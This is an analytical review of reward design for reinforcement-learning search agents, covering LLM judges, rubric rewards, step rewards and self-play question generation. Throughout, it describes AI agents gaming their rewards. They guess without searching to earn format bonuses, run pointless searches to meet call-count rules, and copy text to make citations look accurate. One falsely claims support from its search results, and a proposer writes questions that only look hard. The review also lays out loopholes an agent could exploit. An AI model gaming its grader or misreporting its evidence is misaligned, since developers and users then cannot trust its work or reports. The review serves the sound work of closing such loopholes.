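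The solution did not make other judges safe. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found that six open-weight judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families still accepted answers with no content at high rates. Both studies predate the judges of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how often current judges make this mistake. More recent work on search agents has focused instead on how a judge can give the same answer different scores.

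### The guards in Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, including a stage for search. The team used Qwen3-32B as the judge because the judge had to grade 512 rollouts at every step. It scores each answer between 0 and 1 and gives partial credit for incomplete lists and descriptions.

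The judge grades a rollout only if the agent puts a final answer inside a fixed marker. A rollout that uses up its budget without answering gets −0.1, which is less than a wrong answer gets. The reward can be positive only if at least two tool calls succeeded, and malformed tool calls reduce it by up to half. An earlier version of the reward included a bonus for putting an answer in the marker, but Chang and colleagues removed the bonus after the agent learned to get it by guessing without using any tools.

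The two-call rule stops the agent from earning reward by answering straight from memory, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on what the calls returned. An agent can run two irrelevant searches, ignore the results and give the answer it remembered. This uses only two of the 100 calls it may make. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and look for it by auditing rollouts. The rule also lets through an agent that guesses first and then searches for confirmation, or one that finds an answer key with one call and opens it with another.

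Filtering the questions partly closes this gap. Before training, the model attempted each candidate question eight times without tools, and Chang and colleagues discarded any that it answered correctly even once. This removed about a quarter of the 36,614 candidates. Some questions that the model can answer from memory will have passed the filter, because a model that recalls an answer in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing all eight.

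The model then attempted each remaining question eight times with tools, and Chang and colleagues kept the roughly 2,200 questions it solved one to three times. The same judge graded these attempts and later supplied the reward. If it accepted 10% of wrong answers, as in the example above, 56% of the questions that the model can never solve would pass this filter. The filter is meant to find hard but solvable questions, but it can therefore let in questions on which every reward is an error.

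The last guard concerns what happens to the scores afterwards. Repeated grading of the same answer does not always give the same result, and standard GRPO can magnify small differences. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts score 0 and one scores $\Delta$. More generally, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts lead the rest by $\Delta$, dividing by the sample standard deviation gives each of them an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

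The gap $\Delta$ cancels, so with $G=16$ and $k=1$ the advantage is 3.75 whether the judge gave full marks for a correct answer or 0.1 for a doubtful fragment. Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.94 and the fragment 0.09.

Two runs differed only in this setting. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it, and the run without it was ahead at every matched evaluation. Removing the division limits the influence of small grading errors, but a wrong answer that the judge gives full marks still gets the same 0.94 as a correct one.

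The final tests used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a search service that the agent had not used in training. The search stage raised the BrowseComp score from 34.2% to 37.2% and scores on two other benchmarks by 5.4 and 3.4 points. These gains make it unlikely that the agent had learned only to exploit Qwen3-32B, though they don't show how much each guard contributed.

### Rubrics for long reports

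A research report has no single reference answer, so developers grade it against a rubric. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained the predecessor of DR Tulu 2 this way. For each criterion $k$, a judge gives a score $J_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_kJ_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

Criteria that describe a fault can have a negative weight $w_k$. If two criteria have weight 1 and a fault has weight −1, a report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and commits the fault scores $(1+0.5-1)/2=0.25$.

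An agent can easily satisfy a vague criterion without doing the research. If the criterion requires a report to discuss benchmarks, a sentence naming an invented benchmark may pass. A criterion requiring two specific benchmarks is much harder to satisfy by bluffing, but whoever writes it must already know which benchmarks matter. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of the criteria a language model wrote from memory were specific in this way, compared with 56% when it could read search results first.

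In Shao and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, the program first retrieves pages for each training question, and GPT-4.1 uses them to write criteria that remain in force throughout training. At each later step, the agent writes several reports on the question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, then adds new criteria based on how the reports differ. These include positive criteria for strengths or relevant facts that the rubric has missed, and negative criteria for faults, including attempts to game the score. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate. Another agent might add irrelevant statements with citations to collect the separate reward for citing sources.

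A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report on every criterion. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, since it cannot affect their ranking. From the remaining added criteria, the program keeps a fixed number whose scores have the highest standard deviation. Among eight reports, a criterion that four satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single report satisfies has 0.33.

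This rule keeps the rubric short and useful for ranking, but it is a weak defence against some kinds of gaming. If all eight reports use the same trick, the criterion against it has a standard deviation of zero and the program deletes it. If only one report uses the trick, the criterion ranks low and may lose its place to criteria that split the group more evenly. The program also deletes a criterion once it has eliminated a trick, so GPT-4.1 has to detect the trick again if it returns.

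Shao and colleagues compared types of rubrics by training from two intermediate versions of their agent. The table shows average scores on four long-answer benchmarks.

| Rubric | Training steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 500 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Written from memory for each question | 500 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Written from search results | 500 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
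| Written from search results | 650 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Written from search results, plus evolving criteria | 650 | 54.2 | 58.2 |

Grounding the criteria in search results helped, and letting the criteria evolve added another 0.9 points. This small gain comes from one pair of runs, and the evolving version did slightly worse on HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks. Shao and colleagues expected the gap to widen with longer training but stopped the comparison at 650 steps because of the cost.

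These scores don't measure whether the agent gamed its grader. The general rubric raised the score on a benchmark of scientific questions by 7.2 points and lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks. The agent may have exploited a loose grader, or it may have specialized, because the first three runs trained only on scientific questions. The benchmarks also grade reports against rubrics, so a style that earns undeserved credit in training could earn it in the tests too.

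The direct evidence on gaming comes from a demonstration with a single question, a request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the agent's reports contained Python code, so GPT-4.1 added criteria that penalized irrelevant code. As training continued, fewer reports contained code than under a fixed rubric written from memory. This shows that evolving criteria can suppress an obvious fault that nobody had anticipated. Subtly misleading citations would be a harder test, because GPT-4.1 would have to detect the fault before writing a criterion against it.

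## Does rewarding individual search steps help, or does it open new loopholes?

Step rewards are meant to fix a weakness of final-answer grading, which gives the whole rollout a single score even when the grader is accurate. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout in which a Search-R1 agent had to name the place where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase. The agent retrieved three passages, none of which mentioned Paris, then claimed to know from the search results that the signing took place there. Because the answer was correct, the agent would earn full reward even though its search had found nothing useful and it had made a false claim about its evidence.

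### The case for step rewards

Researchers call the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result credit assignment. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an agent trained with GRPO and rewarded only for its final answers. The agent had to say where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. Its first search showed that the code belongs to Cabo Verde. It then ran the same query twice more and answered "Cabo Verde", but the reference answer was "central Atlantic Ocean".

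GRPO gives the useful first query the same credit as its two pointless repeats. A group in which every rollout fails has no effect on training, even if some came much closer to the answer than others. Such groups are common. In one of Wang and colleagues' training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, all eight rollouts failed on 3,285 of 8,192 questions (40%).

When a rollout succeeds, training also reinforces its useless steps. The 3-billion-parameter model repeated a query in 24% of rollouts before GRPO training and in 42% after. In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) describe a more extreme version in longer tasks, where agents trained only on correctness end up making the same tool call over and over. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that rollouts with repeated queries, malformed queries or no search at all retrieved less of the needed evidence and reached fewer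 correct answers.

The habit doesn't have to involve searching. Xu and colleagues studied a run in which the agent wrote more and more of the markers that open a block of reasoning, until training collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with reward at 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. The markers probably didn't improve the answers.

### Rewards for format and effort

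The simplest step reward is for correct format. An agent that misplaces the markers around a query never reaches the search engine, so a small reward for well-formed output can get training started. In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues tested this with a weight $\lambda_f$:

| | Correct format | Broken format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $1$ | $1-\lambda_f$ |
| Wrong answer | $\lambda_f$ | $0$ |

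They then added a retrieval reward that gave the agent 0.1 if its answer was wrong but the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. The next table shows average exact match on the seven usual question sets for models without instruction tuning.

| Model and method | Outcome only | With format reward | With format and retrieval rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
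| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The format reward helped most where the outcome reward had done badly. It also closed most of the gap between GRPO and PPO at 7 billion parameters, which suggests that much of GRPO's earlier trouble was with format. Jin and colleagues' own results show that the format reward lowered the average in three of four comparisons that used instruction-tuned models of these sizes, although they write that it consistently improves performance. These models could presumably already follow a template. A large $\lambda_f$ also hurt performance, because the agent began to overfit to the format.

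The formula has a loophole. With $\lambda_f=0.4$, the value used for the 7-billion-parameter model, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.4, and the easiest way to get the format right is to guess without searching, as Chang and colleagues found with their own format bonus. Format rewards are still among the safer kinds, because once every rollout in a group is well formatted, they all get the same bonus and GRPO subtracts it out.

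Rewards for effort don't cancel so neatly. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), the first phase of R1-Searcher's training rewarded only correct format and the use of search, before a second phase rewarded answers. An agent can satisfy that first phase with any query at all. *LexiHorizon* (2026) therefore pays for tool calls only in proportion to the answer reward:

$$R_{\text{effort}}=\min(0.005\,N,\;0.15)\times R_{\text{acc}}$$

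Here $N$ is the number of tool calls, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is at most 0.9. A wrong answer earns no bonus no matter how many searches come before it, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls.

This gate protects against wasted effort in failed rollouts but not in successful ones. A correct answer receives a reward of about 0.91 after three calls and 1.04 after 30. Suppose all five rollouts of an easy question are correct, four with three calls and one with 30. Standard GRPO magnifies the small difference in reward, giving the 30-call rollout an advantage of 2 and the others −0.5. *LexiHorizon* also penalizes repetitive rollouts, so the agent would have to vary its extra queries, which is not hard.

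Penalizing searches creates the opposite incentive, to answer from memory or guess. *SAAS* (2026) limits this by penalizing only correct rollouts and adjusting the penalty to the question. If the model can answer without searching, every search is penalized; otherwise, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest used by any correct rollout in the group. A leak would make that minimum too low. In the opera example, an agent that pastes in the whole question and finds the table needs one search, so a rollout that took four searches to find the answer without the leak would lose reward for three of them.

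Singh and colleagues judge the content of each call instead of counting calls. GPT-4.1 labels a search as redundant if it closely resembles an earlier one, and as unique if it is a new query about entities or facts the agent has not yet looked up. The reward penalizes redundant searches and gives some credit for unique ones even when the final answer is wrong. But a unique search may be irrelevant, so an agent stuck on a hard question could collect credit by looking up one unrelated person after another.

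### Rewards for finding the right document

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for retrieving useful evidence. Jin and colleagues tried this by rewarding retrieval of passages that contained the answer string, which lowered the average score in three of the four comparisons above. They suggest that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, since an agent that finds the answer usually gives it. Their test for useful evidence was also weak, because a string such as "1992" or "yes" can appear in a passage unrelated to the question.

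An agent can also make the answer string appear by putting guesses in its query. If it suspects that the answer is Marie Curie or Lise Meitner, it can search for both names and will probably retrieve pages that contain both. If either guess is right, the agent earns the reward for finding the answer. *STAMP* (2026) gives credit for uncovering entities on the path to the answer, but excludes any entity that the question already names. This closes a related loophole, in which an agent could earn credit by searching for the question's own words.

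Much the same happened in query rewriting, a simpler task in which a model turns a user's question into one better query but doesn't answer it. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to do this, using NDCG@10 as the reward. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced two earlier methods, the model tended to settle on copying the original query.

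Copying was a safe choice. On HotpotQA, the original queries already scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained model scored 0.637. Wang and colleagues add that many retrievers have trained on these same benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording can lower the score. An earlier method's prompt had also told the model to leave the query alone if it found nothing better. Their remedy was a new prompt that encouraged exploration, plus a fixed penalty $p$ for an exact copy:

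$$r_{\text{final}}=\begin{cases} r-p & \text{if the new query equals the original}\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Training condition on HotpotQA | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to keep good queries unchanged | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt to explore | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Prompt to explore, with $p=0.02$ | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The prompt removed nearly all the copying. The penalty removed the rest but slightly lowered the score, probably because some of the original queries were already the best available. Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, which is only partly fair, since copying a good query is the right decision if the goal is to find documents. It was a problem because the model stopped trying alternatives that would have scored better. The model could also easily evade the penalty by adding one word to the query.

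The same incentive applies to a search agent's first query. If the corpus has a table like the one in the opera example, a retrieval reward could reinforce pasting in the question as the query even more directly than an outcome reward does.

### Measuring progress without rewarding detours

Suppose a developer has a number $\Phi$ that measures how much of the necessary evidence the agent has gathered. An obvious step reward is the change in $\Phi$ after each search. These changes add up in a convenient way:

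$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}\big)=\Phi_T-\Phi_0$$

If the reward for each step is the change in a potential, $\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed, so the total depends only on where the rollout starts and ends. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is based on this cancellation. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general form, in which later values are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ and the reward for a step is $\gamma\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$.

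The cancellation fails if the developer rewards improvements but ignores setbacks. Suppose progress starts at 0.2 and goes to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 again.

| | Progress | Full change | Positive changes only | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | | | |
| After search 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| After search 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After search 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
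| Total | | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If only positive changes are rewarded, an agent that loses evidence and regains it earns an extra 0.3, and it could repeat the cycle until it runs out of searches. Such setbacks can occur when $\Phi$ is the probability of the reference answer, because a misleading passage may lower it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by rewarding only gains over the previous best, as in the last column. *EG-GRPO* (2026) similarly gives credit for each separate fact only the first time the agent finds it.

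Potential-based shaping is attractive because it provably doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For tasks that end, such as answering a question, the standard version of this guarantee sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each step subtracts what the previous step added, so the last step must subtract whatever is left.

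In the example, the final 0.6 would drop to 0 when the agent answers, so the step rewards would total −0.2 whatever the agent did. All rollouts of the same question start from the same point, so they would all receive this −0.2, and GRPO would subtract it out. A version that keeps the guarantee therefore has no effect on GRPO if the developer simply adds the step rewards to the outcome reward.

Most search rewards therefore keep the final value, because developers want agents to finish with good evidence. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) defends giving up the guarantee in this way for faster learning. But the reward can then rank rollouts differently from the grader. Huang and colleagues tested a bonus of 0.25 for complete evidence on top of an F1 reward. A completely wrong answer with all the evidence then earns 0.25, more than a partly correct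 answer that earns 0.20 with no evidence. In saved rollouts, they found that the bonus preserved most of the original rankings.

### Credit for evidence that makes the answer likelier

Wang and colleagues' Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA) needs no list of correct documents. After each search, a frozen copy of the agent reads the question and all the documents found so far, and the trainer calculates how probable that copy finds the reference answer $y^*$, which has $L$ tokens:

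$$\Phi(D)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log \pi\big(y^*_\ell \mid \text{question},\,D,\,y^*_{<\ell}\big)$$

In ECA, the copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning and queries, so only the documents $D$ can change the measure. Some earlier methods calculated the probability from the whole transcript, which let an agent raise it by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning.

The two variants treat large jumps differently. Suppose the first of three searches moves $\Phi$ from −8 to −4, the second moves it to −7, and the third leaves it unchanged. ECA-Horizon credits the first search with the overall change from −8 to −7, which is 1/6 after scaling. ECA-Step first limits each change to 2 in either direction, so +4 and −3 become +2 and −2, which cancel, and the first search gets no credit.

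ECA then compares each rollout's result with those of four other rollouts and adjusts the ordinary GRPO advantage by up to 0.2 in either direction. The adjustment applies to the query and the reasoning just before it, but not to the final answer. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen cannot receive positive credit. The table shows average exact match, in percent, on the seven question sets.

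| Training method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| ECA-Step | 38.05 | 41.65 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22 | 42.62 |

ECA-Horizon beat GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and by 4.80 with the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the bigger model's better judgment of evidence. But GRPO hardly improved with model size, so much of that gain comes from a weak baseline. ECA-Horizon's lead over GiGPO, which gives step credit by comparing actions taken in similar situations, was 1.53 points. *IG-Search* (2026), which also rewards searches for the information they add, reports a similar lead over GiGPO of 0.9 points with a 3-billion-parameter model.

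ECA-Step's performance depended on how it assigned credit. With the smaller model, giving credit to the query alone, without the reasoning before it, lowered the score to 35.27. Spreading the credit over the whole rollout gave 36.42, and comparing each rollout with the full group, itself included, gave 36.01. All three scores are worse than ordinary GRPO's. The query-only version still produced a training signal in 98% of the groups where every rollout failed, so having a signal in those groups was evidently not enough to beat GRPO.

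The rule against repeated documents had mixed results. With the smaller model, ECA-Horizon repeated a query in 25% of rollouts, compared with 42% for GRPO. But with the larger model, ECA-Horizon repeated queries more often than GRPO, in 8.4% of rollouts compared with 0.7%. The rule covers only exact repeats, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate pages can get past it. They also acknowledge that a document may be essential to the next search without making the final answer more likely. Each search also gets credit for later progress, so a search that finds three new but useless passages can share the credit for a good search that follows it.

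### Separating retrieved from remembered knowledge

ECA rewards finding evidence, but the agent can still ignore that evidence and answer from memory, as the Louisiana Purchase agent did. SOAR is meant to show when this happens. For every query, the retriever returns passages, and the model, in a separate prompt that leaves out the rest of the rollout, lists what it already knows about the query. The agent then sees both the passages and the list, labelled "external" and "internal", and must state which it is relying on before it answers.

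The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for correct format and 0.1 if the answer matches the source the agent named. A program checks the match by comparing strings. Using Claude Opus 4.8 instead raised average accuracy only from 0.416 to 0.419.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how often an agent committed "evidence fabrication", their term for reasoning or answers not supported by the information the agent had been given. People agreed with 197 of 200 sampled verdicts. The results are for a 3-billion-parameter model.

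| Agent | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% |

The overall rate fell by 74.8%. More than three quarters of that reduction came from showing the two lists, before the source reward had any effect. Accuracy rose from 0.372 for Search-R1 to 0.414, compared with 0.386 for the best competing agent.

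The fall in fabrication may overstate how much more the agent relied on research. The judge's instructions define support as facts stated in the information block, and in SOAR that block includes the model's own recollections. If a Search-R1 agent remembers that the signing was in Paris, the judge should mark the claim as unsupported. If a SOAR agent listed the same memory under "internal", the claim would count as supported. This is still an improvement, because a reader can see where the claim came from, but nobody has checked it against a source.

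The source reward can also be exploited. The agent can earn it by naming "internal" as its source and repeating something from its list, true or not. It can also name "external" and copy a wrong answer from a retrieved passage. When all the rollouts in a group are wrong and well formed, their rewards differ only by this 0.1, so training would favour wrong answers that match their stated source.

### Are the gains worth the risk?

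The most informative evidence comes from Huang, Hou and colleagues, who varied one thing at a time. They generated 14,000 questions from linked Wikipedia facts and recorded which passages supported each step, so they could measure coverage, the share of steps for which the agent retrieved the supporting passages. They then trained Qwen3-4B with F1 as the outcome reward and tried several ways of rewarding coverage.

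| Credit for evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.25 |
| Added to the reward for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Given to the query that found the evidence | 54.34 |
| The same credit, shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |
| Given to the query, only in groups with tied answer scores | 52.07 |
| Given to the query, only in groups with differing answer scores | 54.02 |

Crediting the right query improved results by 3.09 points overall and by 4.81 on multi-hop questions. This seems to conflict with ECA, where crediting the query alone hurt results, but the two studies used different models, measures of evidence and outcome rewards. On 1,200 separate questions, the agent's average evidence coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. At the same level of coverage, its answers were not consistently better than before, so it had learned to find more evidence rather than to use it better.

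The last two rows bear on the usual argument for step rewards, which is that they provide a learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. Giving credit only in tied groups, which include those failures, produced a gain of 0.82 points. Excluding tied groups reduced the gain by 0.32 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions where the outcome reward already provided a learning signal. Each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of where credit was given.

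This is useful because step rewards are also easiest to exploit in groups with no correct answers. In other groups, the outcome reward counteracts the step credit for a query that leads to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, only step credit is reinforced. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) changes the outcome credit by at most 10% and never reverses its sign, so its correction disappears in these groups, where the outcome credit is zero. The results above suggest that a developer would lose little by leaving these groups without a correction.

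Leaks are a harder problem. In the opera example, a reward for retrieving the answer string gives full credit for finding the table. ECA would probably give the table more credit than any legitimate page, because a document that states the reference answer next to the question's other clues raises that answer's likelihood the most. The coverage reward would give the table no credit because it isn't on the list of supporting passages, but it would also give no credit for a good source that the list leaves out. The alternative in *EchoSpec*, which makes the answer reward itself depend on evidence, likewise requires a reliable test of what counts as evidence.

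*Proof-of-Use* (2025) warns that monitoring intermediate steps gives models new things to game. The experiments with ECA, SOAR and coverage rewards provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they measured accuracy, repeated queries and unsupported claims in corpora without planted shortcuts. Researchers could test this by adding leaked answers to a corpus and training agents on it with and without credit for evidence.

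For now, the case for step rewards is reasonable but narrow. Gains over the strongest competing methods are mostly one to three points, on models of up to 7 billion parameters that run only a few searches per question. Those gains can justify a small reward for retrieving specific new passages, in groups where the outcome reward also contributes to the training signal, but they are a poor reason to reward agents for searching more or for finding any page that contains the answer.

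## What goes wrong when models write their own training questions?

The rewards described so far depend on good questions, usually with reference answers. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so some developers train a language model to do it. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes questions and answers from source documents. Another copy, the solver, learns to answer them using a search tool. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does, so the loop can run without a person checking either model. But the proposer may write questions that only look hard, and the two models may start to agree on wrong answers.

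### How the loop works

Lower cost is one reason to have a model write the questions. Another is that a proposer trained alongside the solver can keep raising the difficulty, while a fixed set of questions becomes too easy to teach an improving solver anything. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared training both models with training only the solver. When only the solver trained, its training reward levelled off near 0.9, and its scores on two separate question sets rose and then fell. It averaged 44.2% on seven question sets, compared with 49.5% when both models trained. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) also reports limited gains from a frozen proposer, and losses on some multi-hop sets.

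Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, built a loop that two later studies audited. Their proposer receives a Wikipedia passage, called the seed, and a target of one to four hops, where each hop is an entity or fact in a chain. For a four-hop question, the proposer is supposed to pick a fact in the seed, run three searches that each lead to a new fact, and write a question that mentions only the starting point. The solver sees the question but not the seed, and attempts it five times. If $k$ attempts match the proposer's answer, the proposer earns

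$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{5-k}{4} & \text{if } 0<k<5\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

plus up to 0.5 for correct format. A question that the solver gets right once in five attempts therefore earns the most. The solver then trains on the proposer's questions, with exact match as its reward.

Without any human-written training questions, a 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 0.326 on the seven usual question sets after three rounds, almost the same as Search-R1's 0.327. A 7-billion-parameter solver reached 0.372 after two rounds but fell to 0.360 in the third, while Search-R1 scored 0.384.

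The formula does not check whether the proposer's answer is correct. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some answers will be wrong or ambiguous, and they leave protection against reward hacking to future work.

In Search Self-play, the proposer starts from a known answer and gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails, so an unanswerable question would get the highest reward. The method therefore keeps a question only if a model can answer it from the pages the proposer found. The proposer can still get around this check. After reading five biographies, it could ask who was the earliest-born individual, which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible to answer on the open web. Adding four unrelated documents to the check makes such questions more likely to fail it, because one of the documents may describe someone born earlier. With four added documents, the solver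 averaged 60.0% on single-hop and 41.6% on multi-hop questions, compared with 49.5% and 36.7% with no check. With seven, the multi-hop average fell to 35.9%.

### Multi-hop questions that one passage answers

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrained Dr. Zero's proposer from two small models and examined the 33,923 questions that each one wrote. About 20,000 questions in each set were labeled as requiring two to four hops. The proposer based on Qwen2.5-3B ran a search for only one of them, and the one based on Qwen3-4B ran no search for 85%. The answer already appeared in the seed for 96% of these questions with Qwen2.5-3B and 84% with Qwen3-4B.

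One supposedly four-hop question asks on which beach the 2/17th Infantry Battalion first landed during the Allied invasion of Lae, but the seed already states that it landed on Red Beach. A three-hop question asks what the fundamental group of a topological group is. Its reference answer, "Abelian", comes straight from the seed and doesn't answer the question, because it names a property of the group rather than the group itself.

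Dr. Zero's instructions make searching mandatory for multi-hop questions, but the difficulty reward doesn't depend on it. The solver has to find the passage about Lae itself, and if it succeeds once in five attempts, the question earns the maximum reward, which is the most a real four-hop question could earn. The trainer also compares each question only with others that have the same label, so when nearly all the "four-hop" questions come from a single passage, none is put at a disadvantage by comparison with a real one.

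Yue and colleagues used a model to count the hops in 500 questions from each of two competing methods, and found that over 93% needed only one. They did not check their own Dr. Zero questions this way, and instead cited the share of multi-hop questions they had requested, which was 60%. The original proposer may have searched more often than the ones Qian and colleagues trained, but the requested share doesn't show whether it did.

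Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, describe the same failure and a subtler one, in which the proposer visits several documents but writes a question that one of them answers. Their reward for the proposer depends on $h_{\min}$, the fewest distinct queries in any successful solver rollout:

$$r = 0.2+0.8\,\min\!\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\,1\right)$$

If three rollouts succeed with two, six and nine queries, the proposer's reward is only 0.36, because one rollout needed just two queries. With this reward and several other changes, a 9-billion-parameter model's average on six sets of hard research questions rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. But the reward counts unnecessary queries too. SearchMaster uses the same model to propose and answer questions, so the model would increase its reward as a proposer if it routinely ran a few pointless queries before answering.

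### Comparing the full evidence with shortcuts

Dr. Free, the method Qian and colleagues propose, doesn't use the solver's success rate. A program first draws chains of linked entities from Wikidata5M, a large knowledge graph, and pairs each entity with a Wikipedia passage. The proposer receives the chain and the passages and writes a question whose answer is the last entity in the chain. A frozen model, called the anchor, then computes how likely that answer is given different passages.

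Let $\ell(c)$ be the average log-probability per token that the anchor gives the answer after reading the question and the passages $c$. For a multi-hop question, the gain is

$$g=\ell(\text{chain})-\max_{b\in B}\ell(b)$$

Here "chain" means all the passages in the chain together, and $B$ is a set of shortcuts: no passages, the source passage alone, the results of a single search for the question, and each passage in the chain by itself. The proposer earns credit for evidence only if the gain is positive, meaning the full chain supports the answer better than every shortcut does.

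In one example, the chain leads from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence. If $B$ leaves out the source passage, the gain is +1.422. Once $B$ includes it, the gain falls to −0.953. These two numbers show how the contexts compare:

| Passages the anchor reads | Log-probability per token, relative to the full evidence |
|---|---|
| Source passage alone | +0.953 |
| Full evidence | 0 |
| Best of the other shortcuts | −1.422 |

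The full evidence made each token of the answer about four times as likely, on average, as the best of the other shortcuts did. But the source passage alone made each token 2.6 times as likely as the full evidence did, presumably because it contains the answer and the other passages only distract the model. Comparing the full evidence with the source passage alone reduces the question's reward for its evidence from about 1.3 to zero, after a transformation that caps large gains at 3. In another example, comparing the full chain with each single passage lowered the gain from +9.754 to −0.117.

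Qian and colleagues then had GPT-4o try to answer 100 multi-hop questions using only the shortcuts, for each of three methods. The table shows how many it answered correctly.

| Method | From memory | Source passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Dr. Free's chains with a difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

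The chains alone made questions less dependent on the source passage, but GPT-4o could answer almost half of them from memory. Over three runs, Dr. Free's 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 0.371, compared with 0.326 for Dr. Zero. The whole gain came from multi-hop questions. Training the proposer was also more than nine times as fast, because it no longer required solver rollouts.

The shortcut rates are somewhat understated because the audit used the same four shortcuts that training had penalized. A three-hop question that needs only two passages could pass the test, because $B$ contains no pairs of passages. But the test would probably reject a question that can be answered from the table of operas alone, because a single search for the question would find the table.

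The proposer can also adapt to a particular anchor. When Qian and colleagues kept the same anchor for a second round, the solver's training reward was higher than with an updated anchor, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. When they replaced the anchor with the latest solver, the held-out score barely changed, from 0.378 before the round to 0.373 after it.

### Agreement on wrong answers

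A question can require all its passages and still have the wrong reference answer. Suppose a page lists 1908 as the year a city approved a bridge and 1912 as the year it opened. The proposer writes a question asking when the bridge opened, but gives 1908 as the answer. The solver began as a copy of the same model, so it may make the same mistake. If it answers 1908 in one of five attempts and 1912 in the other four, GRPO reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the correct one. The proposer receives the maximum reward because the question appears hard but solvable. In the next round, the solver is more likely to confuse the two dates, and the proposer can get reward from the same confusion in other questions about that page.

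Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, call this co-cheating, though they stress that the term doesn't imply intentional coordination. They measure it by false agreement, the share of solver answers that match the proposer's answer when both are wrong. They ran Dr. Zero with two Qwen3.5 models and saved the source document, the proposer's answer and five solver answers for the questions at every step. After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra derived its own reference answers from the source documents and graded the saved answers, leaving about 14% of cases unresolved.

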